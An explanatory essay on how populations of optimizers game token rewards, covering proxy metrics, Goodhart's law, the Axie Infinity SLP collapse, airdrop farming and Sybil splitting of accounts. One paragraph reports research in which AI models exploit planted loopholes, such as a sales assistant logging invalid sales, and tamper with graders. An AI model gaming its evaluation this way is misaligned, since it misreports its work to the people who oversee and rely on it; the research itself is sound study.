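# What gamed token economies teach about populations of optimizers exploiting designed incentives

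## Token rewards, and what it means to game them

In a token economy, a project rewards people with tokens, which are transferable units on a blockchain, for doing things the project wants done. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that anyone can read. Since the late 2010s, game studios, exchanges and payment networks have used token rewards to attract players, traders and capital. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) cites a total of $4.56 billion for the tokens that projects gave away in 2023 alone. Much of this money went to people who gamed the reward, meaning that they worked out what the payment rule measured and supplied exactly that, whether or not it was useful to the project. Because the payments are recorded on a public ledger, outsiders can measure much of what these people did.

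### Accounts, tokens and contracts

On Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts many of these projects, an account is a pair of cryptographic keys with a public address. The owner signs transactions with the private key, and everyone else sees only the address. The Ethereum project's page *Ethereum accounts* states that creating an account is free, and its page *How to create an Ethereum account* states that no application asks for individual registration. People use accounts through a program called a wallet, which can manage several accounts at once.

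Tokens can stand for almost anything. Ethereum's *ERC-20 Token Standard* gives examples such as reputation points, the skills of a game character and shares in a company. Fungible tokens are interchangeable, like coins, while each non-fungible token (NFT) is unique and may represent a particular creature or plot of land in a game. Holders can usually sell either kind on outside markets, so a token reward is close to a cash reward as long as somebody is buying.

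A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that carries out an "if this, then that" rule. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, compares it to a vending machine, where the right input produces the promised output without a shopkeeper. In a reward programme, the contract releases tokens to any address that meets its conditions. The documentation describes it as an advantage that nobody has to wait for a human to interpret the result, but this also means that nobody checks, at the time of payment, whether a claim fits what the programme is meant to reward.

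Projects create new tokens as rewards (emission) and offer uses that destroy tokens (sinks). In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain games, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how players earn tokens by acting in the game and spend some of them there, for instance to breed new creatures. Part of what they spend goes to a "burn address", from which no one can retrieve it, and part goes to a treasury, which may pay it out again, so only the burned part is strictly a sink. When projects emit more tokens than the sinks destroy, the supply grows, and the price holds up only if new buyers absorb the extra tokens. Kivilo, Norta and colleagues (2026) remark in *Designing a Token Economy* that developers often do not fully understand the incentives they create for users.

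An airdrop is a free distribution of tokens to accounts that meet certain criteria, usually based on past activity. In 2020 Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, made 400 of its UNI tokens available to each address that had used it before. Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish (2024), in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, put the value at roughly $1,200 per address at the time. According to Messias and colleagues, a project might reasonably want an airdrop to attract new users in the short term, keep users involved over the long term, and favour those who create most value for others. Play-to-earn games pay players continuously, in tokens or NFTs, for winning battles or completing tasks. Axie Infinity, in which players breed and fight digital pets, became the best-known example. Similar apps pay people for walking or running, which they verify using the phone's GPS.

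### A goal, a proxy and a payment

All these programmes share a structure. A designer wants some outcome G, such as a lasting community of users, but cannot observe G directly or cannot write it into a contract. The designer therefore picks a proxy M that the ledger records, such as the number of transactions, and the rule pays r(M) to any account. Each agent chooses the action that maximises r(M) minus its own cost. In research on automated decisions, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the same structure to model a job applicant who knows which information a hiring algorithm uses and picks the change to her record that maximises the algorithm's score minus the cost of the change.

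A small invented example shows how G can drop out of the calculation. A new payment network wants people to buy things from shops through it, so G is the number of shop purchases. Its contract counts transactions of any kind (M) and pays $2 in tokens for each, up to 50 per account. Every transaction carries a fee of 20 cents. A purchase also costs the buyer a dollar's worth of trouble, because few shops accept the network yet, and this buyer has only ten purchases to make. Alternatively the buyer can swap one token for another and back again, which takes no trouble at all. Leaving price movements aside, the options look like this:

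| Action | M | G | Reward | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten purchases | 10 | 10 | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| Ten purchases, forty swaps | 50 | 10 | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| Fifty swaps | 50 | 0 | $100 | $10 | $90 |

The agent's best action contributes nothing to G. Under the cap, each real purchase takes the place of a swap that would cost the agent a dollar less. Changing the size of the reward does not help, because a purchase is not worth making until the reward reaches $1.20 per transaction, and at that rate a swap already earns a dollar of profit. The problem is that M counts both actions the same. The designer could count only payments to shops, but this would stop working once somebody opened a sham shop.

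A buyer who gets more than a dollar's worth of private benefit from paying through the network will make the ten purchases, but still does best by filling the rest of the cap with forty swaps. One account can therefore contain both real use and padding, so it is safer to classify actions than people.

### What counts as gaming

An agent games a reward rule when it takes an action that the rule permits and that raises M, and with it the agent's reward, but leaves G no higher than it would have been without the action. The last condition follows Miller and colleagues' distinction between gaming and improvement. In their framework, an adaptation is an improvement if it causes a positive change in what the decision-maker cares about, and gaming if it changes only the decision-maker's estimate. They also prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is as hard as discovering which features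 cause the outcome and which merely accompany it. A designer who knows only that good users tend to make many transactions therefore cannot yet predict what paying for transactions will do.

This definition of gaming does not depend on the agent's motive. The term "farmer" does, because in airdrops it means someone who performs rewarded actions mainly to collect and sell the reward. Farmers often game, but they don't have to. The definition also does not assign blame. Miller and colleagues note that people who call something gaming often mean that it is bad, usually for whoever operates the system.

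Several neighbouring activities fall outside the definition:

- Hacking breaks the rule. A hacker makes a contract do something its designer never offered, such as releasing tokens to an address that met no condition. After an episode of gaming, the contract has worked as announced. (The code is itself the rule that the blockchain enforces, so where code and announcement differ, the announcement has to serve as the standard.)
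- Fraud deceives a counterparty. Halaburda and colleagues mention a participant who reportedly earned $194,800 from the referral scheme of DoorDash, a food delivery company, through 487 accounts. If a scheme promises one bonus per person, 487 accounts amount to 487 false statements about who is claiming. A contract that pays addresses, and asks nothing about the people behind them, has received no such statement. The border between gaming and fraud therefore runs through the terms of each programme.
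- Ordinary use raises G along with M, or would have happened without any reward.
- Arbitrage means buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear. The profit comes from a gap between other traders' prices, not from the designer's reward, and the trade tends to close the gap.

Many real actions earn a large reward but add only a little to G. These are not gaming under the definition, though a designer may regret rewarding them just as much.

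### A hard case

Suppose a person moves funds through a bridge, a service that transfers tokens between blockchains, onto a new network only because an airdrop seems likely. The person uses one account and breaks no rule. Is this gaming?

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used a points system to decide which addresses were eligible for its airdrop. Under the Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications*, an address earned one point for bridging funds in, another for making transactions in two distinct months, another for six distinct months, and so on. An address needed three points, according to *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* by Nansen, the analytics firm that helped design the rule, so one bridge transfer and one small transaction a month for half a year could have been enough. The Foundation announced the criteria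 only after the qualifying period had ended, so anyone who did this to qualify was guessing.

Whether the person is gaming the reward depends on what G was. Halaburda and colleagues distinguish rewards for regular use from rewards for inputs that improve a platform for others, no matter who supplies them. Their natural example of the second kind is liquidity, meaning funds available for other people to trade against. If Arbitrum wanted capital on its network and the person put the bridged funds to use there, the action served G and was not gaming, even if the motive was purely mercenary. Nansen, however, describes the aim as rewarding "organic participation". By that aim, six perfunctory transactions by someone who plans to leave add nothing, and the person is gaming the rule even with a single account.

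Some behaviour fails on either reading. Before its airdrop, LayerZero, which builds software for sending messages and assets between blockchains, published a list of unwanted conduct in *Addressing Sybil Activity*. The list includes bridging $0.01 back and forth just to have used a chain. One cent provides no useful liquidity, and moving it shows no interest in the network. LayerZero calls this "sybil activity", but the term "Sybil accounts" usually means many accounts controlled by one person. Moving a cent takes only one account, so the two ideas are better kept separate.

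A project may simply want high activity figures, perhaps to impress investors. The farmer then delivers what the designer wanted, and the figures mislead whoever relies on them. Whether behavior counts as gaming always depends on the stated purpose of the reward, and designers often state that purpose vaguely.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They show that how M relates to G among the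 cases with the highest M depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If ξ follows a normal distribution, M slowly loses its correlation with G. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the correlation turns negative, and pushing M further does harm. In that setting, even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal can mislead anyone who selects more narrowly than about the top 49 per cent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that ξ is independent of G. They find a benign case, in which the correlation fades while G keeps rising, and a harmful one, in which the largest discrepancies go with the smallest values of G, so that maximising M drives G to its minimum. Token rewards can resemble the harmful case, because agents produce the discrepancy on purpose. In the example above, fifty swaps give M = 50, G = 0 and ξ = 50. David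 Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classify such deliberate gaming separately, as adversarial Goodhart, in their taxonomy of Goodhart effects, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

Machine-learning researchers use the term specification gaming for a similar failure in software. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define it as behaviour that a model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under the evaluation. They built eight settings that each contain a loophole. In one, a sales assistant cannot reach its quarterly quota with valid sales but can log invalid ones. Every frontier model they tested exploited the loophole at least sometimes in most settings. In four pairs of open models, the version further trained by reinforcement learning, in which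 a model learns from a numerical reward, exploited the loopholes 32 to 170 per cent more often than its predecessor. These rates come from tasks designed to contain a loophole. On long engineering tasks without a planted one, *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 per cent. Specification gaming is also broader than gaming as defined here, because it includes tampering with the grader, which would count as hacking in a token economy.

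### Evidence from public ledgers

Gaming is usually hidden from researchers, so Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose an indirect test. They estimate the correlation between a performance measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count toward rewards, and suspect gaming if the correlation falls. They found such a fall in data from one public-sector organisation.

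Researchers can see much more on a blockchain. Messias and colleagues could collect 583,137 claims from the Arbitrum airdrop and more than 47 million transfers of its token, and follow what the recipients did next. Real money was at stake. At a launch-day price of about $1.38, Halaburda and colleagues value the tokens that Arbitrum set aside for users at roughly $1.6 billion. Anybody who could install a wallet could take part, so the participants were not students in a laboratory. A contract's terms are also public, so a researcher can often, though not always, compare the exact rule with the exact response. According to *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023), half of twelve notable airdrops between 2014 and 2022 were retrospective, meaning that the tokens came after the project had launched. Where the criteria also came late, as at Arbitrum,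 people had to guess the rule when they acted.

The most serious weakness is that the data record addresses rather than people. Nansen counted 625,143 eligible addresses for Arbitrum, but any estimate of how many people held them rests on guesses about which addresses belong together. Motives also have to be inferred. Messias and colleagues identified 3,569 addresses as belonging to exchanges and used them to detect sales. This shows fairly reliably that a recipient sold, but not why. As Halaburda and colleagues point out, a genuine user may sell because she does not want so much of her wealth in one token.

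The ledger also records M far better than G. Researchers find it as hard as the designer did to tell from transactions whether a network gained a loyal community, and most studies fall back on a second proxy, such as whether an address is still active some months later. The record is even less complete for games. Most of the games that Yu and colleagues classify are hybrids, which keep ownership on a blockchain and run other parts of the game elsewhere, so researchers can see payments but may not be able to see play.

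Finally, researchers study well-known programmes. Messias and colleagues chose nine widely recognised airdrops and tried to vary the type of project, but all nine were prominent enough to be worth farming. Researchers are unlikely to write a paper about a modest reward scheme that nobody exploited. The ledgers are therefore much better evidence of how people game a rule, and how far they will go when the prize is large, than of how often token rewards fail.

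## Axie Infinity: paying players in a token the game creates

Sky Mavis, a studio in Ho Chi Minh City, launched Axie Infinity in 2018 and attracted only a few thousand players in its first year. By the end of 2021, about 2.5 million people were playing every day, many of them for income. By the middle of 2022, even the best players who used borrowed creatures could earn only about 31 cents a day. Most of the evidence suggests that the collapse would have happened even if all the players had been honest, although Sky Mavis has at several points blamed bots for inflating the token in which it paid players.

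### How the economy worked

A new player needed a team of three Axies, the game's creatures. Axies are NFTs, which players bought from one another on a marketplace that charged a 4.25 per cent fee. When Stone, Doucet and colleagues analysed the game in late 2021 for Naavik, a games research firm, the cheapest team cost about $350. That was roughly 40 per cent of an average monthly salary in the Philippines, where more than half of the players lived.

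The team then earned Smooth Love Potion (SLP), a fungible token with no limit on its total supply. Players received a fixed amount of SLP for completing a set of daily quests. They could earn more, up to a daily maximum, by beating computer-controlled opponents in "adventure mode". They also received a variable amount for each win against another player in the "arena". An allowance called energy limited how many arena battles could earn SLP, and accounts with more Axies received more energy.

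Players used SLP mainly for breeding. An owner paired two Axies, paid a fee in SLP and in the game's second token, AXS, and some days later had a third Axie to keep or sell. Each Axie could breed at most seven times. The game burned the SLP but sent the AXS to a community treasury, according to Lai, Fan and Cai's *Quantitative Analysis of Play-to-Earn Blockchain Games*. Newcomers were the natural buyers of the new Axies because they could not start without a team. *NFTs* (2022), a formal model of such games, shows that if breeding is profitable, it will continue until the price of a new creature falls to the cost of the tokens used to make it. Players' pay therefore depends on other players arriving. If newcomers bid less for Axies, breeders cannot afford to bid as much for SLP, and everyone who sells SLP earns less.

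Many players did not own their Axies. The terms of service forbade one person from using several accounts at once, so an owner with many Axies could profit from them only by finding other people to play. Owners therefore lent teams to "scholars" for a share of the SLP. An owner moved three Axies to a new address, kept the private key, and let the scholar play. Companies called guilds did this on a large scale. The largest, Yield Guild Games, bred Axies to lend out and had lent to about 20,000 players by early 2022, according to McGregor and Gordon (2022) in *Millions of players in poor countries earned real money on Axie Infinity*. Its scholars kept 70 per cent of their earnings, the manager who trained them took 20 per cent, and the guild took 10 per cent. Other managers often took more. A co-founder of Sky Mavis estimated to Stone and colleagues that scholars made up 60 to 65 per cent of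 the roughly 2.35 million people who held Axies.

The arrangement paid well for a time. McGregor and Gordon describe a Filipino teacher they call Pablo, who lost his job during the pandemic and borrowed a team in return for 40 per cent of his winnings. Within two months he was earning up to $80 a week, twice his pay as a teacher.

### Why supply outran use

A simple equation captures the weakness in this design. Let N be the number of players and n the number who join in a given month. Let e be the SLP that each player earns in the month, and c the SLP that a breeder burns to produce one Axie. If each newcomer needs three newly bred Axies, and nobody breeds for any other reason, then the supply of SLP changes over the month by

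ΔS = eN − 3cn

The first term depends on the number of players, and the second on how many are arriving. The two are equal only if n/N = e/3c, so the supply of SLP stays constant only while the player base keeps growing at that percentage rate, which no game can do forever.

An invented example shows what happens when growth slows and then stops. Suppose each player earns 3,000 SLP a month and breeding an Axie burns 1,000 SLP, so breeding a newcomer's team of three burns 3,000. Newcomers start earning the month after they join, and nobody leaves. Each newcomer pays $300 for a team, and breeders spend all of that money buying SLP from players. The last column divides the newcomers' money among the existing players, which is the most an average player can earn unless somebody else buys SLP.

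| Month | Players at start | Newcomers | SLP minted | SLP burned | Change in supply | Newcomers' money per existing player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300m | 300m | 0 | $300 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 600m | 600m | 0 | $300 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,200m | 600m | +600m | $150 |
| 4 | 600,000 | 0 | 1,800m | 0 | +1,800m | $0 |

The trouble begins in month 3, when as many people join as in month 2. They are now a smaller fraction of the player base, so players mint tokens twice as fast as they burn them, and the average income halves. In month 4 nobody joins, so nobody needs a new Axie, and 600,000 players keep minting a token that no longer has a use. All of this happens without anyone using a bot or breaking a rule.

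The designer can lower the growth rate at which supply balances, though never to zero, by reducing e or raising c. Neither change increases the money in the last column. If Sky Mavis halves the SLP that everyone earns, each token may fetch up to twice as much, but the same newcomers' money goes to the same number of players. To raise total income, the game has to attract money from somewhere else, such as speculators or people willing to pay for entertainment.

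The real game differed from the equation in two ways. Players also bred Axies to win more battles, which burned some SLP even when no newcomers joined. And Axies did not die, so a newcomer could buy a used team, which burned no SLP. This second effect grew as Axies accumulated. About 8.4 million existed by the end of October 2021. By mid-2022 there were 11.3 million, and players had permanently given up fewer than 150,000, according to Naavik's follow-up to the analysis by Stone and colleagues.

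### From the 2021 boom to the end of SLP rewards

The boom began after Sky Mavis finished moving Axies to Ronin, its own low-fee blockchain, on 28 April 2021. McGregor and Gordon report 38,000 daily users that April and 1.9 million in September, so the number more than doubled each month on average. While growth was this fast, players burned SLP about as quickly as they earned it. Stone and colleagues found that the supply of SLP was mostly flat between June and August. According to Fortune (2021), Sky Mavis took in $21 million from the game between 2018 and 1 July 2021, and another $485 million by late August.

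Signs of trouble appeared while the number of players was still rising. SLP's price peaked at $0.3645 on 2 May 2021. From late September it traded at around seven cents, about 80 per cent lower, and October's revenue was 45 per cent below August's peak of $364 million, as Forkast reported. Stone and colleagues put minting at 100 to 200 million SLP a day in this period and burning at 50 to 100 million. Daily users peaked only in December, at 2.5 million according to McGregor and Gordon and 2.7 million according to Roberts (2022) in *Axie Infinity flamed out*.

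Sky Mavis intervened several times. On 10 August 2021 it halved the SLP available from daily quests and adventure mode, to 25 and 50 a day respectively. On 23 September it raised the SLP cost of breeding by an average of 66 per cent. Stone and colleagues doubted that this would help, because players already lacked reasons to breed, and a higher price would discourage them further. On 29 October Sky Mavis stopped paying SLP to accounts with a matchmaking rating (a score that rises with wins and falls with losses) below 800. The price of SLP continued to fall and reached $0.0094 on 3 February 2022. The 150 SLP that a player could earn in a day had been worth $55 at the peak and was by then worth $1.41.

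The largest cut came that month. In an announcement quoted in Bertillo's *Why Axie Infinity is Removing Rewards in Adventure and Daily Quest*, Sky Mavis said that players were creating about four times as much SLP each day as breeders burned, and that the economy required "drastic and decisive action now" or it would risk "total and permanent economic collapse". Roughly 40 per cent of the new SLP came from adventure mode, 44 per cent from battles between players and 14 per cent from daily quests. Sky Mavis ended the SLP rewards for adventure mode, around 130 million SLP a day, and for daily quests, around 45 million. According to FXStreet (2022), this removed 56 per cent of the daily supply of new SLP. It did not affect the SLP that people already held.

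On 23 March 2022 a hacker stole about $620 million in cryptocurrency from the bridge between Ronin and Ethereum, and in May prices fell across the whole crypto market. By mid-June, Naavik estimated that a player with a rating of 2,200, among the best in the game, could earn 44 cents a day with their own team. A scholar with the same rating would keep 31 cents if the manager took 30 per cent, or 22 cents if the manager took half. The minimum daily wage in the Philippines was about $8.45. The cheapest Axie cost $3.33, down from a peak of $340.76 the previous August.

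Later in 2022 Sky Mavis moved SLP rewards from the original game to a successor, Axie Origins. BitPinas, a Philippine crypto news site, reported in *SLP Rewards Removed in Axie Infinity Classic (V2), Added in Axie Origin* that players would now also need SLP to craft items, which created a second sink, and that Sky Mavis expected to issue much less SLP. Sky Mavis ended these rewards on 7 January 2026, saying that bots were farming a game with fewer and fewer players, as BitPinas reported in *Sky Mavis Halts SLP Rewards in Axie Origins to Curb Bot Farming*.

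### Did gaming cause the collapse?

Sky Mavis gave more than one account of what the rewards were for, so it is unclear which players were gaming them. Its stated mission included giving players economic opportunities, and a scholar who played every day and sold the SLP to pay the rent was fulfilling it. By February 2022, Sky Mavis was saying that rewards should go to skilled play and to social activities that improve the ecosystem. By that standard, repeating an easy adventure level every day for the SLP was gaming, since Sky Mavis had intended adventure mode to help people learn to use their Axies.

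If the official figures are right, this behaviour was almost universal. At a maximum of 50 SLP per account, 130 million SLP a day would mean that 2.6 million accounts were earning the maximum, about as many as were active at the peak. Sky Mavis may instead have calculated the daily total by multiplying the maximum by the number of accounts.

This farming did not necessarily cause the collapse, and the same announcement allows a rough test. If minting was four times burning, and battles between players produced 44 per cent of the minting, then those battles alone created about 1.8 SLP for every SLP that breeders burned. Sky Mavis also cut the rewards for winning them by up to a third, but even cutting every reward by the full third would have left the ratio at about 1.2. The arena was the part of the game that Sky Mavis most wanted people to play, and it was harder to automate than adventure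 mode. Even without adventure mode and the daily quests, skilled play would therefore have produced more SLP than breeders burned. This assumes that burning would have stayed the same, and it counts any bots in the arena as honest players, but the gap is wide enough that neither assumption seems likely to reverse the result.

#### Dependence on growth

In a passage that Stone and colleagues quote, Sky Mavis acknowledged before the collapse that the economy would at first be "dependent on growth and new entrants", as in any startup, and said that outside sources of money would come later. Every, an online business publication, compared the model to a Ponzi scheme because payouts to existing players depended on money from new ones. The collapse can be explained without fraud, because the team, the investors and ordinary players all knew about this dependence and discussed it openly, which Every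 noted as a large difference from a Ponzi scheme.

The timing fits this explanation well. Revenue fell in the autumn of 2021 while the number of daily users was still rising. This was possible because most of Axie's revenue came from breeding fees, as Lai and colleagues found in records of 206 million transactions, rather than from all its users. Before the number of players began to fall, Stone and colleagues had built a model in which monthly revenue declined even as the player base kept growing, at a slowing pace. The actual outcome was worse because players left. A forecast like Stone and colleagues' deserves more weight than an explanation produced afterwards, but it doesn't explain why growth slowed when it did.

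One finding in Lai and colleagues' data seems to conflict with the growth explanation. The number of new players per day peaked at 382,642 in November 2021, when SLP had already lost most of its value. According to the equation, a rush of newcomers should have increased burning and supported the price. Two facts probably explain the discrepancy. The player base was already so large that even a record number of arrivals could be too small in proportion. There were also already plenty of Axies, so an owner who set up an account for a new scholar could often supply it with existing Axies instead of breeding more.

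#### Play as wage labour

There is strong evidence that most people played for money. Games normally lose players steadily, but Stone and colleagues found that the share of new players still active was about the same after 90 days as after 30, at 25 to 30 per cent. They likened this to the retention rate of a job. When a co-founder asked on Twitter in May 2021 what people liked best about Axie, nearly half of the respondents chose the economy and 15 per cent chose the gameplay. *Dressed to Gamble* (2024), a study of another blockchain game, cites a 2020–21 survey of Axie players that found little intrinsic motivation and a good deal of stress about meeting daily quotas.

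Lai and colleagues grouped 9.4 million addresses by behaviour. About 70 per cent were "dabblers", who hardly took part, and another 30 per cent mainly farmed SLP. Only 0.44 per cent were "normal players", who took part in all the game's activities at a moderate level. They infer that scholars held all the addresses in the first two groups, or 99.5 per cent of the total, because these addresses rarely transferred Axies. That inference is too strong, because someone who bought three Axies and just played with them would also rarely transfer any. The co-founder's estimate that scholars made up 60 to 65 per cent is more believable.

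It is less clear how much this contributed to the collapse. Stone and colleagues list scholars who cashed out as the first reason for SLP inflation, because these players sold their SLP instead of breeding with it. But the buyer of a token can still burn it. If all scholars had bred Axies with their earnings, they would have burned more SLP but then needed somebody to buy the Axies. The game was short of final customers, people who would spend money without expecting a return. Stone and colleagues make this point elsewhere, comparing the game to a carnival with plenty of attendants and too few visitors willing to pay for the rides. In this respect, wage labour mattered because it crowded the game with people who came to earn, without adding such customers.

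Wage labour probably also sped up the decline. By January 2022 even highly skilled scholars were earning less than the Philippine minimum wage, and in February the game had 1.7 million daily users, a third fewer than at the start of the year. People who had joined for the money had little reason to stay. Their departure hurt those who remained, because players earned more SLP per win at higher ratings and kept their ratings up partly by beating weaker opponents. Naavik modelled a player whose skill did not change while the weakest competitors left. Over about seven months the player's rating fell from 1,200 to 950, which at mid-2022 prices cut potential earnings from 13 cents a day to less than three. Pablo went back to teaching, though he kept playing and lent out the Axies he had bought.

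#### Bots

In 2021 Sky Mavis clearly thought bots were a problem. Adventure levels were the same every time, which made them easy to automate, and Stone and colleagues read the August 2021 cuts partly as an attempt to shift rewards toward the arena and away from bots. Cajuday's *Axie Infinity Update* quotes Sky Mavis as saying it introduced the minimum rating in October "to eliminate poor in-game behavior". There is little evidence of how large the problem was. In September 2021 Sky Mavis banned accounts that abused the energy system, which affected about 30,000 Axies, or less than half a per cent of those in existence at the end of October. The true extent could be much larger, because this figure covers only the abuse Sky Mavis caught, though some of that abuse may not have involved bots.

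A bot account adds to the supply of SLP in the same way a human player does, once somebody has obtained three Axies for it. But people quit when other work pays better, while a script costs very little to run and can keep collecting a few cents a day after they have gone. One would therefore expect bots to matter more after a collapse than before it.

The later history is consistent with this. According to Sky Mavis, fewer people played Origins while the rewards in ranked battles stayed the same, and bots took advantage of this in the higher ranks. In Axie Infinity's *Lunacian Lounge Episode 2 Recap*, a team member said SLP farming was accelerating so quickly that waiting one more month would have endangered the next phase of the economy. The recap also reported a surplus of 12 million Axies, with the cheapest priced at $2. Sky Mavis also made its other reward token, AXS, harder to farm.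 DL News reported that from 21 January 2026 players received bAXS, a version of AXS that they cannot transfer to another account.

This explanation also calls for caution. Neither announcement gives the share of SLP that went to bots. A co-founder of Sky Mavis noted that players burned 250 million more SLP than they created in 2025, so bots cannot have been flooding the market over that year as a whole, although they may have been by the end of it. Sky Mavis had also stopped developing new features for Origins to work on another game. It acknowledged that changing the game's design would have been the ideal remedy, but it chose the one that needed no developers. Bots are a plausible reason for the 2026 decision, but the case that they caused the 2021–22 collapse is weak.

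#### The theft and the market crash

SLP had lost 97 per cent of its value by 3 February 2022, seven weeks before the theft in March. October's fall in revenue and the loss of a third of daily users also came before the theft. The theft, which was a hack and not gaming, and the crash in May both did further damage. After the theft, Sky Mavis temporarily halted all transactions on Ronin, and players who were already angry about the February cut could not withdraw their money.

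These events make it hard to judge the February cut. Before news of the theft broke, SLP had stabilised at about two cents, more than double its low, and a smaller economy might have settled there. Most players still would not have regained their old income. The cut had removed the 75 SLP a day that anyone could earn from quests and adventure mode, so they would have had far fewer tokens to sell at the higher price.

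### Was Axie typical?

Comparisons with other games support only part of the argument. In *NFT Games*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined trades in 12 games up to 2023 and concluded that players in nine of them did not, on average, profit from trading. They found a negative mean profit in only six of the nine, and added one game because its median profit was negative and two because the most common result was a loss.

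Axie is one of Gao and colleagues' three exceptions, with an average profit of $197 per trade, but this figure is doubtful. They also report an average price of $203 across all Axie sales and $332 for first sales. These imply that resold Axies sold for only about $9 each, which is inconsistent with an average gain of $197. They also treat the first sale of every NFT as a sale by the developer, but in Axie the first seller was usually the player who bred the creature. They leave SLP out of the profit figures because they consider the amounts trivial, but it was the whole income of scholars, who had no Axies to trade. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that losses were common in such games, but poor evidence about whether other reward tokens failed as SLP did.

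Some of Axie's features appear elsewhere. *Dressed to Gamble* describes ICE Poker, a game in the virtual world Decentraland whose rules let owners of the required clothing lend it to players who cannot afford their own. In CryptoKitties, the game about breeding digital cats that inspired Axie, most players who bred collectible "vintage" cats lost money, according to earlier research that Lai and colleagues cite. CryptoKitties had no equivalent of SLP and paid nobody a daily wage, so farmers did not cause those losses.

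## Airdrops and the splitting of one person into many accounts

In Axie Infinity, a second earning account required three more Axies and, under the terms of service, another person to play them. Most airdrops have no such requirements, so one person can collect the reward many times by spreading activity over many accounts. How much that person gains depends on how the airdrop calculates rewards.

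### Sybil attacks and false names

Splitting one person into many accounts is usually called a Sybil attack, a term from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work such as storing files. These networks guard against a faulty or hostile machine by giving the same task to several machines, but this gives no protection if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for the forging of multiple identities. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

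Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something neither could do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one. Even then, an attacker can create as many false identities as its resources allow, so a machine ten times as powerful as the weakest one the network admits can pass as ten machines. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can pass it any number of times under different names. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help, because an attacker with enough identities to meet the vouching requirement can admit any number of others.

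Cryptography does not stop one person from holding many accounts. Douceur suggests that an identity could be a hash, or short fingerprint, of a public key, and an Ethereum address is similar. Nobody else can forge the address, and it persists across transactions, but it doesn't show how many other addresses its owner has.

An airdrop farmer also needs fewer identities than Douceur's attacker, who had to control a substantial share of a network's identities to corrupt it. Each additional account that qualifies for an airdrop brings in its own payment.

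In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied the same problem in online auctions that sell several goods at once. They define a false-name bid as one made under a fictitious name, such as a second email address. An auction is false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under a single name is every bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do.

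Their example uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each winner pays the loss that their presence causes to the other bidders. Suppose Ann values each of two goods at $7 and the pair at $14, while Bob wants only the pair, which he values at $12. If Ann bids under one name, she wins both goods and pays $12, because that is what Bob loses. If she bids under two names, each wanting a different good for $7, both names win. The first name's presence deprives Bob of goods worth $12 to him but lets the second name win a good worth $7, so the first name pays the $5 difference. The second name pays $5 for the same reason, so Ann pays $10 in total and saves $2.

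Without false names, truthful bidding is always a best strategy in this mechanism, which is the main reason economists like it. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the goods to the people who value them most. Suppose, using the numbers above, that two separate people each want one good for $7. An auction that always did so could not charge either of them much more than $5, because either could still win by claiming a value just above $5. To keep Ann from splitting, it must charge her no more than about $10 for the pair. But then a person who values each good at only $5.50 can bid as Ann would, win both for about $10 and make a profit, although Bob values the pair more. The difficulty depends on bidders like Bob, for whom the goods are worth more together than apart. When a seller offers identical units and no bidder values an extra unit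 more than the one before, the original mechanism is false-name-proof.

An airdrop is simpler than an auction because recipients do not bid. By analogy with auctions, an airdrop is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using more than one account.

### When splitting pays

Suppose an account with activity x, for instance x dollars sent over a bridge, earns a reward r(x) and costs c to run. The cost includes the fees for funding the account and the trouble of operating it. A person who divides the same activity equally among k accounts is left with

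k·r(x/k) − k·c

A single account leaves r(x) − c, so splitting pays when

k·r(x/k) − r(x) > (k − 1)·c

The left side is the extra reward and the right side is the cost of the extra accounts. The four invented rules below all pay $100 to one account with 100 units of activity, but they pay very different amounts when a person splits that activity across several accounts.

| Rule | r(x) | One account with 100 units | Four accounts with 25 units each |
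|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x | $100 | $100 |
| Square root | $10√x | $100 | $200 |
| Capped | $4x, up to $100 | $100 | $400 |
| Square | $x²/100 | $100 | $25 |

The square-root rule is concave, so each unit in an account earns less than the one before it. Moving some units to a new account lets them earn the higher rate again. A cap is harsher, because units above it earn nothing until the holder moves them to another account. If each account costs $5 to run, three more cost $15, far less than the gain under either rule.

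The square rule is convex, so each unit earns more than the last. Nobody would split an account under it, but it favours large holders and gives small users a reason to merge. Four people with 25 units each would earn $6.25 apiece on their own and $25 apiece if they ran everything through one account and shared the proceeds.

Only a linear rule keeps the total reward the same when people split or merge accounts. If r(x) is the reward for an account of size x, then r(x + y) must equal r(x) + r(y) for all x and y, and the only rules that satisfy this without ever giving a negative reward have the form r(x) = ax. Since each account has a cost, people then have a slight reason to keep to one.

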